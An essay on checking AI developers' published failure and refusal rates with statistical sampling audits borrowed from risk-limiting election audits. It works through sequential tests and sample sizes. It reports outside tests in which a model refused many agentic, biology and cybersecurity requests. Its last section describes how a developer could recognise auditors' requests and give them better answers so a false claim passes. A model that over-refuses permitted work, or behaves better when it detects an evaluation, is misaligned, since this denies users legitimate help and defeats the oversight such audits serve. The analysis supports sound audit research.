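# Statistical sampling audits of AI developers' claims about model behavior

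## What developers claim and how election audits work

Companies that build large AI models publish figures about how those models behave, such as the share of harmful requests a model refused or the share of conversations in which it gave an unsafe answer. The company chooses the requests, runs the model, grades the answers and announces the result, so people outside the company mostly have to take the result on trust.

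A statistical sampling audit would replace some of that trust with evidence. An outside auditor draws a random sample of the model's answers, reads them, and checks whether the published figure is consistent with the sample. Election audits are the best-developed example. Computers count most votes in the United States, but they can have bugs or be hacked, and supporters of the losing candidate have no reason to believe a total just because a machine printed it. Officials in some places therefore run a risk-limiting audit, in which they read randomly drawn paper ballots until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The method dates from 2007. According to *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020), Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia required it by statute by 2020, and officials had piloted it more than fifty times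 in thirteen states and in Denmark.

An audit of an AI model needs a definite developer claim to test. A developer claim is a published statement about model behavior that can be expressed as a rate with a limit, such as "fails on fewer than 1% of requests". The failure rate is the share of a stated set of requests on which the model's answer counts as a failure, and the refusal rate is the share that the model declines. Some published figures are already in this form, but others would have to be put in that form before anyone could test them.

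### Three published claims

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each major release describing its tests of the model. The card of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sent the model harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts where the answer did not help with the requested harm. The rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%) through the API, which programmers use, and 99.53% (± 0.08%) on claude.ai, the consumer site. The model refused no harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.34% of them on claude.ai.

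The figures for harmful prompts correspond to failure rates of 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference for the same model. The difference comes from the system prompt, standing instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation on claude.ai but left out of the API tests. To check either figure, an outsider needs to know which setup it describes, the rule for grading answers, and either the prompts themselves or enough detail about how Anthropic chose them to draw more of the same kind. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. Another grader might well pass one of these answers, in which the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer.

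Outside testers face further obstacles. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so a customer who typed in the same prompts would be testing a different system. Anthropic also revises its test set between cards, enough to shift the scores it gives for older models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor on 9 November, ten weeks after the card.

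A claim from earlier in the year comes closer to the form an auditor wants, because it gives a rate with a limit. Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, has safeguards that pass some queries to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that these safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". Outside testers got very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes a test in which Fable 5 refused about 35% of long agentic tasks, and reports that the testing company Vals AI found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

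The testers' numbers are consistent with Anthropic's. Most people's sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking, so a safeguard can fire on almost every question in a specialist test and still fire rarely in general use. Testers can't learn how often it fires in general use by writing their own questions, however many they write. They would need a list of all sessions in some period, a definition of a session, and a record of whether the safeguard fired in each. They would also have to ask which sessions Anthropic's average covers, since the announcement was published on launch day. Reading the responses might not be enough to tell whether the safeguard fired, because in the agentic test the switch to the weaker model appeared in a separate log event and not in the response.

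The third example concerns live traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of crisis or unhealthy attachment, and how much an update to GPT-5 improved the answers they get. It also reports scores from "offline" tests, each with more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI picked because they were likely to draw out bad answers.

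| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated drop in substandard answers, live traffic | Compliant answers on the hard test, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide, self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, 97% |

The 65% drop in substandard answers in live traffic is the figure that matters most to users and the hardest to audit. OpenAI doesn't state the starting rate, so these answers could have fallen from 10% of sensitive conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Without a stated rate, an auditor has no limit to test. The hard test sets can't supply one, since OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. To check the drop directly, an outsider would need conversations from before and after the update, and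 OpenAI's "taxonomies", the detailed guides that define which conversations count as sensitive and which answers are acceptable.

Even with all of that, some uncertainty would remain. OpenAI says its prevalence estimates "may change materially" as its methods mature. It also notes that a system must tolerate false alarms to find a useful share of such rare conversations, much as a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. When its clinicians graded the same answers, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

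### How many claims an outsider can check

In *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers to see whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field rubric, and only 21% (about 13) were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the description of the test protocol was incomplete, or readers lacked access to what the developer had used for the evaluation.

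Ambiguous wording is easy to find. Anthropic writes in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests", but nobody can test that claim until "rarely" has a number. A developer can fix ambiguous wording, or a protocol described in too little detail, by writing a better document, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard for this purpose. But however carefully Anthropic defined a session, readers still could not see the sessions behind "less than 5%". Sampling audits are meant to address this lack of access, though they depend on someone having fixed the wording and the protocol description.

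Chaudhury graded only 61 claims and presents the study as a proof of concept. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true. But a larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, also at ICML in 2026, found a similar pattern. Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by the benchmark project HELM. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies use different scales, so Chaudhury's 21% and Mahule's 38.1% aren't comparable, but in both studies most claims leave readers relying on the developer's word.

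### The risk-limiting audit

An election result is also a claim. Appel and Stark use "outcome" to mean who won, not the exact tally. A machine can miscount several hundred votes and still report the right winner, and an audit of the outcome allows for such errors. The counterpart for an AI model would be the claim that its failure rate is below 1%, whether the true rate is 0.3% or 0.6%. The important quantity is the margin, the distance between the true or reported figure and the value at which the claim would be false. A candidate with 60% of the vote in a two-way race has a margin of ten points in this sense, because the claim to have won fails at 50%.

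A risk-limiting audit is any post-election procedure with a known minimum chance, fixed in advance, of correcting the reported outcome if it is wrong. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit lets a wrong outcome stand. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Many US states instead require officials to check a fixed share of the votes, such as the 1% of precincts that California law prescribes. Appel and Stark point out that such audits generally give no assurance of detecting a wrong outcome, let alone correcting it. Checking 1% may be far more than necessary in a landslide and far too little in a close race.

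The risk limit is the largest chance that an audit will fail to correct a wrong reported result. People often confuse it with the chance that the final result is wrong, and *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains the difference. Suppose machines report the wrong result in 20 of 1,000 contests, and officials audit all 1,000 with a risk limit of 10%. The 980 correct results stand, because only a full hand count can overturn a result, and a full hand count would confirm these. Of the 20 wrong results, at most two on average go uncorrected, so at most about 0.2% of the final results are wrong. The 10% applies only to the contests the machines got wrong, and it doesn't show how many of those there were. For the same reason, a developer whose claim passed an audit with a 5% risk limit could not say that the claim was 95% likely to be true.

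Election audits rely on paper ballots because officials need a record of the votes that faulty or hacked counting software cannot alter. The computer scientist Ronald Rivest called this requirement software independence, meaning that even if nobody notices a problem in the software, it must still be possible to detect any error it causes in the outcome. Ballots that voters mark by hand meet this requirement, but paperless touchscreen machines do not, because the software under audit writes the only record of the votes. A recount would just repeat whatever the software had stored.

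A printout does not necessarily solve the problem. Some machines take the voter's choices on a screen and print a paper ballot, which the voter can inspect. Appel and Stark cite an experiment in which such a machine was set to misprint one vote on every ballot, and only 7% of voters noticed. By their arithmetic, a machine hacked to steal 5% of the votes would still steal 4.65%. The voters who noticed could not prove the error, since they might have been mistaken or lying, and no official would cancel an election because one voter in 285 complained. Auditors who later sampled these ballots would check the count against a record that the machine had already corrupted.

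Before drawing a sample, auditors need a manifest, which lists all the records they could select. In Lindeman and Stark's illustration, the manifest covers 71,026 ballots in 350 batches, with 227 ballots in batch 1 and 903 in batch 2. Auditors compare the manifest's total with the number of ballots in the reported results, and they should also recount the batches they open. A ballot missing from the manifest cannot be selected, so an inaccurate manifest can make the stated risk limit false.

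They also need to know that the ballots in the boxes are the ones the voters cast. A compliance audit checks this by reviewing custody, seals and procedures to establish that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. Lindeman and Stark want affirmative evidence of this, and write that without it a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". Appel and Stark argue that if the paper ballots are untrustworthy, no procedure can limit the risk, and a full hand count could even replace a correct result with a wrong one.

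Once auditors have a trustworthy set of ballots, they draw some at random, read them under rules fixed beforehand, and continue until the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result wherever the two disagree. The audit needs the full count to provide a guarantee, because a sample alone can raise doubts about a result but can't resolve them.

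### A worked example

Lindeman and Stark describe a polling audit whose arithmetic observers can check with a pencil. Auditors read the sampled ballots without using the machine's reading of each one. (In a comparison audit, they compare the two readings, which usually takes fewer ballots but requires much more of the voting system.) The audit's risk limit is 10%.

Suppose the machines give one candidate 60% of the valid votes. The auditors subtract one percentage point, to allow for the true share being slightly lower than reported, and work with 59%. They set a running number, T, to 1 and draw ballots at random. The same ballot can be drawn more than once. Each vote for the reported winner multiplies T by 1.18. Each valid vote for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82, and a ballot without a valid vote changes nothing. If T rises above 9.9, the auditors accept the result and stop. If it falls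 below 0.011, they count all the ballots by hand.

The multipliers compare two possibilities, a real win with 59% of the vote and a tie. A randomly drawn ballot is 59/50, or 1.18, times as likely to favor the reported winner in the first case as in the second, and 41/50, or 0.82, times as likely to go against the reported winner. T therefore measures how much better the sample so far fits a 59% win than a tie. If the race is a tie, the two multipliers average exactly 1, so T doesn't tend to grow and has only about a one in ten chance of reaching 9.9. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is smaller still.

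The audit can stop after as few as 14 ballots if all of them are for the winner, which takes T to 10.15. It usually takes longer. With 60 votes for the winner among the first 100, T is about 7.3 and the audit continues; with 72 among the first 120, T reaches about 10.9 and the audit stops. If the sample kept splitting evenly, T would fall below 0.011 after about 270 ballots, and the hand count would begin. An unnecessary hand count is possible even when the result is right, but the chance is at most 1% if the winner's true share is 59% or more. Allowing more than one point of slack would lower that chance but lengthen the expected audit.

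The audit examines an average of 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. Halving the lead over 50% from ten points to five quadruples the number of ballots, and reducing it from five points to two multiplies the number by about eight.

The number of ballots an audit must check hardly depends on how many were cast. In the 2008 presidential election, 13.7 million Californians voted and Barack Obama reportedly received 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that roughly 97 ballots would have been enough to confirm that he carried the state, if his true share was at least that large. Had his share been 52%, the audit would have needed 3,860 ballots, still under 0.03% of those cast. This is a large part of the method's appeal for AI models, which answer enormous numbers of requests. An audit would be difficult, however, if a model's true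 failure rate were very close to the claimed limit, because it would need a much larger sample.

### What makes it work, and whether AI claims qualify

The guarantee depends on five conditions, and elections with hand-marked paper can meet all of them.

1. There is a fixed and countable set of records. Once voting ends the set of ballots stops growing, and the manifest gives every ballot a place on the list.
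2. The records exist before the audit and do not depend on the software. Voters mark the paper themselves, and a faulty counting program cannot go back and change the marks.
3. Nobody can foresee the random draw. Anyone who knew which ballots the auditors would pull could leave those alone and tamper with the others.
4. People agree on how to read each record. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, the state's canvassing board could not interpret about one ballot in 10,000, out of 2.4 million. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers disagreed on roughly one in four.
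5. There is a full count to fall back on. When the sample fails to support the result, officials can find out what the true result was and put it in place of the wrong one.

Every one of these is open to question for AI models. Requests keep arriving while the auditors work. The usage log, the developer's stored record of real requests and answers, comes from the developer's own computers, so it is more like a paperless voting machine than a hand-marked ballot. An auditor who writes new test requests instead of using the log gets trustworthy records, but they are not records of real users' conversations.

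There are three broad views on whether the method can work despite these differences. The most optimistic is that sequential sampling is enough: auditors send randomly drawn requests, update the evidence after each answer, and confirm or reject the published rate without relying on the developer's word. The second is that a dishonest developer defeats such a test by recognizing the auditor's requests and giving them better answers than ordinary users get. The third is that auditors need access to the company's internal records and systems, because those would settle the question.

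## The case for checking a claimed rate by sequential sampling

A failure rate is an average, because if each failed answer scores 1 and each acceptable answer scores 0, the average score over a set of requests is the share that failed. Election auditors already use random samples to test claims about averages. On the optimistic view, anyone who accepts their method for vote counts should accept it for a claimed failure rate, because the mathematics is the same.

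In some ways a model is easier to audit than a human institution. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, by the MIT computer scientists Cen and Alur, compares auditing a model with auditing a company's hiring staff. To test the staff for discrimination, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved, give them a stack of applications and watch them decide. That takes a lot of time and money, and people can behave differently when they know someone is watching. An auditor can send a model as many test requests as they like. With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read answers, which shows how the finished model behaves while the developer keeps its weights, data and code private. The same procedure still works after the developer changes the model's design.

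Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component, and they think it is often sufficient. They describe the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI would behave in practice". That guarantee fails if a developer can spot the auditor's requests and alter the answers. If the answers are genuine, an auditor can use the election method almost unchanged.

### From vote shares to failure rates

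The statistician Philip Stark showed in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (2020) that many kinds of election result can be checked by testing whether a list of numbers averages more than 1/2. In his method, SHANGRLA, auditors give each ballot a non-negative number according to a fixed rule. In a race between Alice and Bob, a vote for Alice scores 1, a vote for Bob scores 0, and a ballot with no valid vote scores 1/2. Alice won if and only if the average over all the ballots is above 1/2. Similar rules handle ranked-choice voting, proportional representation and several other systems, so the same statistical test works for all of them.

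The useful case for AI claims is the supermajority, where a candidate must win more than some fraction f of the valid votes. A vote for the candidate scores 1/(2f) and a vote for anyone else scores 0. If the candidate gets exactly the fraction f, the average score is f × 1/(2f), which is 1/2. A larger share raises the average above 1/2.

A claim that the failure rate is below some limit p0 is a claim that passing answers have a supermajority of more than 1 − p0. To test it, auditors can score each passing answer 1/(2(1 − p0)) and each failure 0. The claim is true exactly when the average score is above one half, so any test that election statisticians have built for that question will work. With a limit of 1%, a pass scores about 0.50505, and the average is 0.5 if exactly 1% of answers fail, about 0.504 if 0.2% fail, and about 0.495 if 2% fail.

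Auditors can also borrow Stark's approach to claims with several parts. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate below 1% in each of 16 policy areas, the number in Anthropic's test of harmful prompts. Auditors can run 16 tests, each with a risk limit of 5%, and confirm the whole claim only if all 16 succeed. Stark doesn't correct for the number of tests, and no correction is needed, because if the claim is false in any area, auditors will confirm it only if the test for that area wrongly succeeds, which has at most a 5% chance. However, even an honest developer needs a large enough sample in every area for the claim to be confirmed.

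When auditors can't find a ballot that should exist, Stark's method counts it in the way least favorable to the reported winner. Someone auditing an AI model could likewise count a request that returns an error as a failure. Otherwise a developer could improve its rate by returning errors on difficult requests.

### Why auditors assume the claim is false

A statistical test determines whether the data are strong enough to reject an assumption, called the null hypothesis. In a risk-limiting audit, the null hypothesis is that the announced result is wrong. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes auditors as testing the hypothesis that "the assertion is false". For the 1% claim, the null hypothesis is that the model fails on 1% of requests or more.

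A test directly limits only the error of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Someone relying on a safety figure mainly wants protection against confirming a false claim, so that has to be the error limited to 5%, even though this may look harsh on the developer.

A model that fails 1% of the time will answer 100 requests in a row without a failure about 37% of the time, and one that fails 2% of the time will do so about 13% of the time. An auditor who presumes the developer's claim true would have no reason to change their mind after 100 clean answers, and the developer would pass. If the auditor instead presumes the claim false, those answers are modest evidence that it is true, and the audit continues.

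Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption because both determine who bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes compliance and doesn't require disclosure, a company has no incentive to give auditors evidence, since a shortage of evidence works in its favor. If the law presumes non-compliance, the company wants auditors to have enough data to reject that presumption. Cen and Alur don't recommend one presumption for every case, but they work out the details of their framework under a presumption of compliance.

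Presuming honesty makes sense when an audit could lead to an accusation. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether a provider overcharges customers by overstating the number of tokens in its answers. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill. The auditor starts by assuming that the provider reports honestly and flags it only when there is strong evidence against that, which limits the chance of wrongly accusing it of cheating. A developer that publishes a failure rate is in a different position, because it chose to make the claim and wants other people to rely on it. It seems fair to ask that developer to prove the claim.

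Declining to confirm a claim is weaker than refuting it. An auditor who wants to be able to confirm or refute a claim can compute what Waudby-Smith and colleagues call a confidence sequence. After each answer, the auditor tests every possible failure rate against the answers so far and keeps the rates that haven't been rejected. These form a range that narrows as the evidence grows. With a probability of at least 95%, the range contains the true rate at every step of the audit. The auditor confirms a claimed rate of below 1% once the whole range lies below 1%, and refutes it if the whole range lies above 1%. While the range still includes 1%, the auditor can't do either.

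### How the sequential test works

The auditor needs two numbers before starting: p0, the limit in the developer's claim, and p1, a guess at the true failure rate. The guess must be lower than p0. The auditor then sets a running number T to 1, draws a request at random, sends it and grades the answer.

- If the answer passes, multiply T by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0).
- If it fails, multiply T by p1/p0.
- If T reaches 1/α, where α is the risk limit, stop and confirm the claim.

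This procedure updates a running number as the polling audit does, but its multipliers compare the failure rates p1 and p0 instead of a win and a tie. The general method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945.

With a limit of 1%, a guess of 0.2% and a risk limit of 5%, each pass multiplies T by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.0081, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. The auditor confirms the claim when T reaches 20.

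T can be thought of as a gambler's fortune, an interpretation that *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) takes from earlier work on betting. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets against the assumption that the claim is false. Each pass increases the fortune by about 0.81%, and each failure reduces it by 80%. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.002/0.01) = 1. If the true rate is above 1%, the average multiplier is below 1 and the auditor tends to lose money.

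The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Under this inequality, a gambler who starts with one dollar, can't go into debt and plays only fair or losing games has at most a one in k chance of ever holding k dollars. Suppose the gambler plans to leave on reaching 20 dollars. However the gambler bets, the average amount they leave with can't exceed one dollar. If more than one in 20 such gamblers left with 20 dollars, their money alone would bring the average above one dollar, and the others couldn't offset it because nobody can hold less than zero. The chance of reaching 20 dollars is therefore at most one in 20.

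If the developer's claim is false, T has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditor continues. This makes the test sequential, so the auditor can look at T after each answer, pause, ask for more budget, or stop early, and the risk limit stays at 5%.

Ordinary significance tests don't let an auditor check the results repeatedly and stop early, because they assume the sample size was fixed beforehand. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. An auditor who stopped at the first favorable result could therefore find support for a false conclusion.

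Statisticians call a running number like T an e-process. By definition, it is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when someone decides to stop sampling. Wald's ratio is the simplest example, but the methods researchers have recently applied to AI models mostly use others.

The test depends on the requests being drawn at random from the set the claim covers. Zhou and colleagues study auditors who search for a model's weak spots, and they note that such a search can't measure average performance. They use e-processes for a different purpose, testing one hypothesis that no weak spot exists and another that the auditor's search will find one.

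### A 1% claim worked through

With the numbers above, each clean answer adds about 0.00805 to the natural logarithm of T, and the logarithm of 20 is about 2.996. Dividing 2.996 by 0.00805 gives 372.2, so 373 clean answers in a row are enough to confirm a failure rate below 1%. Each failure subtracts 1.609 from the logarithm, which takes 200 more clean answers to make up. An audit with one failure therefore needs 573 clean answers, and an audit with two needs 773.

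If the model fails on 0.2% of requests, the first 373 answers have about a 47% chance of all being clean, in which case the audit stops there. Other runs take longer, and the average over all runs is about 620 answers. If the model fails on exactly 1% of requests, the chance of 373 clean answers is only about 2.4%. The auditor could also confirm the false claim later, after one or more failures, but by Ville's inequality, the total chance of confirming it is at most 5%.

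An auditor can therefore confirm a 1% claim about a model that answers millions of requests by grading a few hundred to a thousand answers. This small workload is the best argument for the optimistic view, but it depends on the model being much better than its developer claims. The table below holds the limit at 1% and the risk limit at 5%, and assumes that the auditor guesses the true rate correctly.

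| True failure rate | Margin below the 1% limit | Clean answers that would suffice | Extra passes needed per failure | Average sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8 points | 373 | 200 | 620 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | 595 | 138 | 1,940 |
| 0.8% | 0.2 points | 1,485 | 111 | 13,800 |
| 0.9% | 0.1 points | 2,968 | 104 | 57,300 |

The average sample size is the logarithm of 20 divided by the average amount that one answer adds to the logarithm of T. For a true rate of 0.8%, that amount is 0.992 × 0.002018 − 0.008 × 0.2231, or about 0.000217, which gives 13,800 answers. The developer's claim is true at both 0.8% and 0.2%, but confirming it at 0.8% takes 22 times as many answers. Halving the margin from 0.2 points to 0.1 roughly quadruples the sample, as it does in elections.

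A small difference takes fewer samples to detect when the rate is low, because answers that nearly all pass vary much less than votes that split evenly. A candidate who wins a two-way race with 50.2% of the vote is also 0.2 points above half, but a polling audit of that race at the same risk limit would take about 374,000 ballots on average, far more than the AI audit needs.

Anthropic found that its model failed on 0.47% of harmful prompts in the claude.ai setup. If Anthropic had claimed a rate below 1%, an auditor who could draw more prompts of the same kind and agreed with its grading would need about 1,700 answers on average to check the claim. If it had claimed a rate below 0.5%, the margin would be 0.03 percentage points and the audit would probably be impractical. A developer that wants outsiders to confirm its claims quickly should therefore publish limits well above the rates it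 measures.

#### When the guess is wrong

The auditor doesn't know the true rate, so p1 is a guess. Wald proved that if the guess is right, no other sequential test needs a smaller average sample. If it is wrong, the risk limit still holds, because the fair-game argument works for any p1, but the audit may waste samples or fail to reach a conclusion.

Suppose the auditor guesses 0.2% and the true rate is 0.8%. The claim is true, but failures occur four times as often as the auditor guessed, so T tends to shrink and has only about a one in seven chance of ever reaching 20. Otherwise, the auditor could sample forever without confirming the claim. With this guess, T tends to grow only if the true rate is below about 0.5%.

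Stark describes the same problem in election audits that take the reported vote share as their guess. In his solution, ALPHA, the auditor revises the guess before each draw, using the results so far. The bets remain fair as long as each guess comes before the result it applies to, so the guarantee still holds. In some of Stark's examples, where the reported winner had won but the reported shares were wrong, this reduced the sample by five orders of magnitude. An AI auditor would do well to use an adaptive test of this kind, but a narrow margin would still require a large sample. At 0.8%, the test needs an average of 13,800 answers even with a correct guess.

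#### When the developer shares its grades

A comparison audit can require fewer answers when the failure rate is close to the claimed limit. Suppose the developer provides a fixed list of answers with its own grade for each, and 0.8% are graded as failures. If the true rate on that list is 1% or more, then at least 0.2% of the entries must be failures that the developer graded as passes. An auditor who regrades 1,497 random entries and finds no such errors can confirm the claim, because the chance of missing them all would be at most 0.998 to the power of 1,497, or just under 5%. That is about a ninth of the 13,800 answers needed in the polling version.

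The saving comes from using the developer's grades, because only its grading mistakes count against the claim, not the failures it reported correctly. SHANGRLA reduces audits of this kind to the same test of whether a list of numbers averages more than one half, and it can tolerate a few mistakes if the sample is larger. However, the auditor would have to trust the developer's list and stored answers, unlike an auditor who sends fresh requests.

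### Results from AI audits so far

The most direct application of the election method to AI is a Princeton senior thesis on fairness in hiring, *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025). Under the four-fifths rule, a common test for discrimination in the United States, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The thesis presents two risk-limiting audits for checking compliance with this rule, one for two groups and one for several. Auditors can keep requesting more data and can stop early if the model is fair. The thesis uses real employment datasets collected for Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

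The audits caught every violation, which is about what we would expect, since the method should nearly always lead to a full check of a model that breaks the rule. With several groups, the audits sampled 66% of the data on average before confirming that a fair model was fair. That is far more than the 0.03% of ballots in the California example, probably because a sample of the same size is a much larger share of a small dataset. The method still saved a third of the work, but a few hundred records may not be enough for an audit.

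Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found that a sequential audit needed fewer queries when a model exceeded the tolerance by a wider margin. They trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and allowed the rate of high-income predictions to differ between men and women by up to five percentage points. Two networks had a gap of about 17 points, and the audit needed about 200 queries on average to detect the violation. Two others had a gap of about nine points. For these, the audit used about 2,400 queries on average, and between a quarter and a third of the runs reached no verdict within the budget of 4,000.

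The hardest case used a different measure, which compares men and women among those who actually earn more than $50,000. Two networks exceeded the five-point tolerance, with gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, but 70% to 80% of the audits ended without a verdict. Pitsiorlas and colleagues use compliance as the null hypothesis, so a regulator who still presumed compliance after an inconclusive audit would clear most of the violators, whereas a risk-limiting audit would leave the claim unconfirmed.

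Their stopping thresholds come from Wald's test, but they don't claim exact error limits for them, because the simple version of that test compares two possible rates and the fairness question involves a range. They also found that access to the raw scores behind a model's decisions could cut the average number of queries for one network from 2,349 to 708. With those scores, though, the audit measures a gap in scores, which is only a stand-in for the gap in decisions.

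Researchers have also used e-processes on language models. After each answer, the token-counting audit multiplies its running number by a factor that depends on how far the reported token count exceeds an estimate of what the text should have needed. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) uses an e-process to put a lower limit on the probability that paraphrasing test questions does not degrade a model's performance. In both, the auditor stops at a threshold that Ville's inequality justifies. The statistics carry over to language models, although neither study tests a developer's published failure rate.

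### Fixed pools of prompts

Testers often have a fixed pool of prompts, such as a benchmark, and want to grade as few of the answers as possible. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for this. The tester runs both the model and a smaller one on the whole pool, then uses their disagreements and the main model's uncertainty to decide which answers are most worth grading. The tester draws those answers more often but gives each one less weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. An e-process turns the results into a range for the model's error rate that remains valid whenever the tester stops.

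The experiments used three benchmarks, with pools of about 68,000 to 128,000 questions, and sampling continued until the range was five percentage points wide. CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than a standard e-process. On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the number fell from 8,144 to 3,242, which is 2.8% of the pool. A simpler version, without the smaller model and with uniform random draws, needed 37% to 46% fewer, which means much of the gain doesn't depend on clever selection.

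*CELEUS* also uses a simulation to show what can go wrong without a properly sequential method. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, was supposed to give a range that missed the true value at most 5% of the time. Its range missed 16.1% of the time, because it used the same answers both to decide how to sample and to calculate the range. CELEUS's range missed about 2% of the time.

These savings are only in grading, since the tester still has to send every prompt in the pool to the model. The selection rule also uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, which an outsider with plain black-box access may not see. A range five points wide is too wide to check a claim about a 1% limit. An auditor would have to sample for much longer, and the savings at that precision might be different.

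#### From the pool to all prompts

A developer's claim is usually about prompts in general, and a pool is only a sample of those. Even if the tester graded every answer in the pool, the failure rate over all prompts could, by chance, be higher than the pool's. CELEUS therefore uses half of its 5% error allowance for the uncertainty from grading only part of the pool, and the other half for the uncertainty in generalizing from the pool to all prompts.

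The second step uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. The tester widens the range on each side by the square root of ln(2/δ)/(2N), where N is the number of prompts in the pool and δ is the step's error allowance. With 10,000 prompts and an allowance of 2.5%, each side widens by about 1.5 percentage points (the square root of 4.382/20,000).

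A tester can't confirm a 1% claim with a correction that large. Even if the model passed on all 10,000 prompts, the tester could say only that its failure rate was below about 1.5%. Grading more answers wouldn't help, because the correction depends only on the size of the pool. The correction falls below one percentage point with about 22,000 prompts and reaches 0.2 points with about 550,000.

Tighter bounds help a lot. Hoeffding's formula has to hold for every possible failure rate, including rates near 50%, where samples vary most, so it is far too cautious for rare failures. Suppose the whole pool of 10,000 contains 20 failures, a rate of 0.2%. With the same 2.5% allowance, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in a given number of independent tries, puts the upper limit for all prompts at about 0.31%. The correction shrinks from 1.5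 points to about 0.1. Even with 80 failures in the pool, the upper limit would be just under 1%. If the tester has graded only part of the pool, the same calculation works with the highest pool rate consistent with the sample.

*CELEUS* leaves to future work the problem of finding tighter bounds that stay valid at every stopping point. Generalizing from the pool to all prompts is easier, because the pool's size doesn't change during the audit, so an ordinary fixed-sample bound is enough. An auditor who can draw new prompts can avoid the correction by running the sequential test on fresh random prompts, as in the 1% example.

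These bounds all assume that the pool is a random sample of the requests the claim covers. No formula can correct for a pool selected for another purpose, such as OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult conversations, because the difference between that pool and ordinary requests isn't due to chance.

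## The case that a dishonest developer can pass a sampled test

The developer under audit produces each of the model's answers only after the auditor asks for it, whereas paper ballots exist before an election audit begins. A developer that can tell which requests come from the auditor can therefore handle them more carefully than other users' requests.

Suppose a developer claims a failure rate below 1%, but its model fails on 2% of ordinary requests. If the model fails equally often on the auditor's requests, the sequential test will confirm this false claim at most 5% of the time. But if the developer lowers the failure rate on the auditor's requests to 0.2%, the test will confirm the claim after about 620 answers on average, just as it would for a model that failed on 0.2% of all requests. The 5% limit still holds, but only for the answers the auditor receives, and the test's conclusion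 about those answers is correct.

A larger sample doesn't help, because the extra answers also come from the developer. A dishonest developer would need to change only a few answers to pass. The test can confirm the claim after 373 clean answers, and a model that fails 2% of the time would fail on only about seven or eight of 373 requests.

All this assumes that the developer is willing to cheat and can recognize the auditor. Recognizing the auditor may be easy in an official audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) states that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify a platform in advance.

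### Meta's ad library

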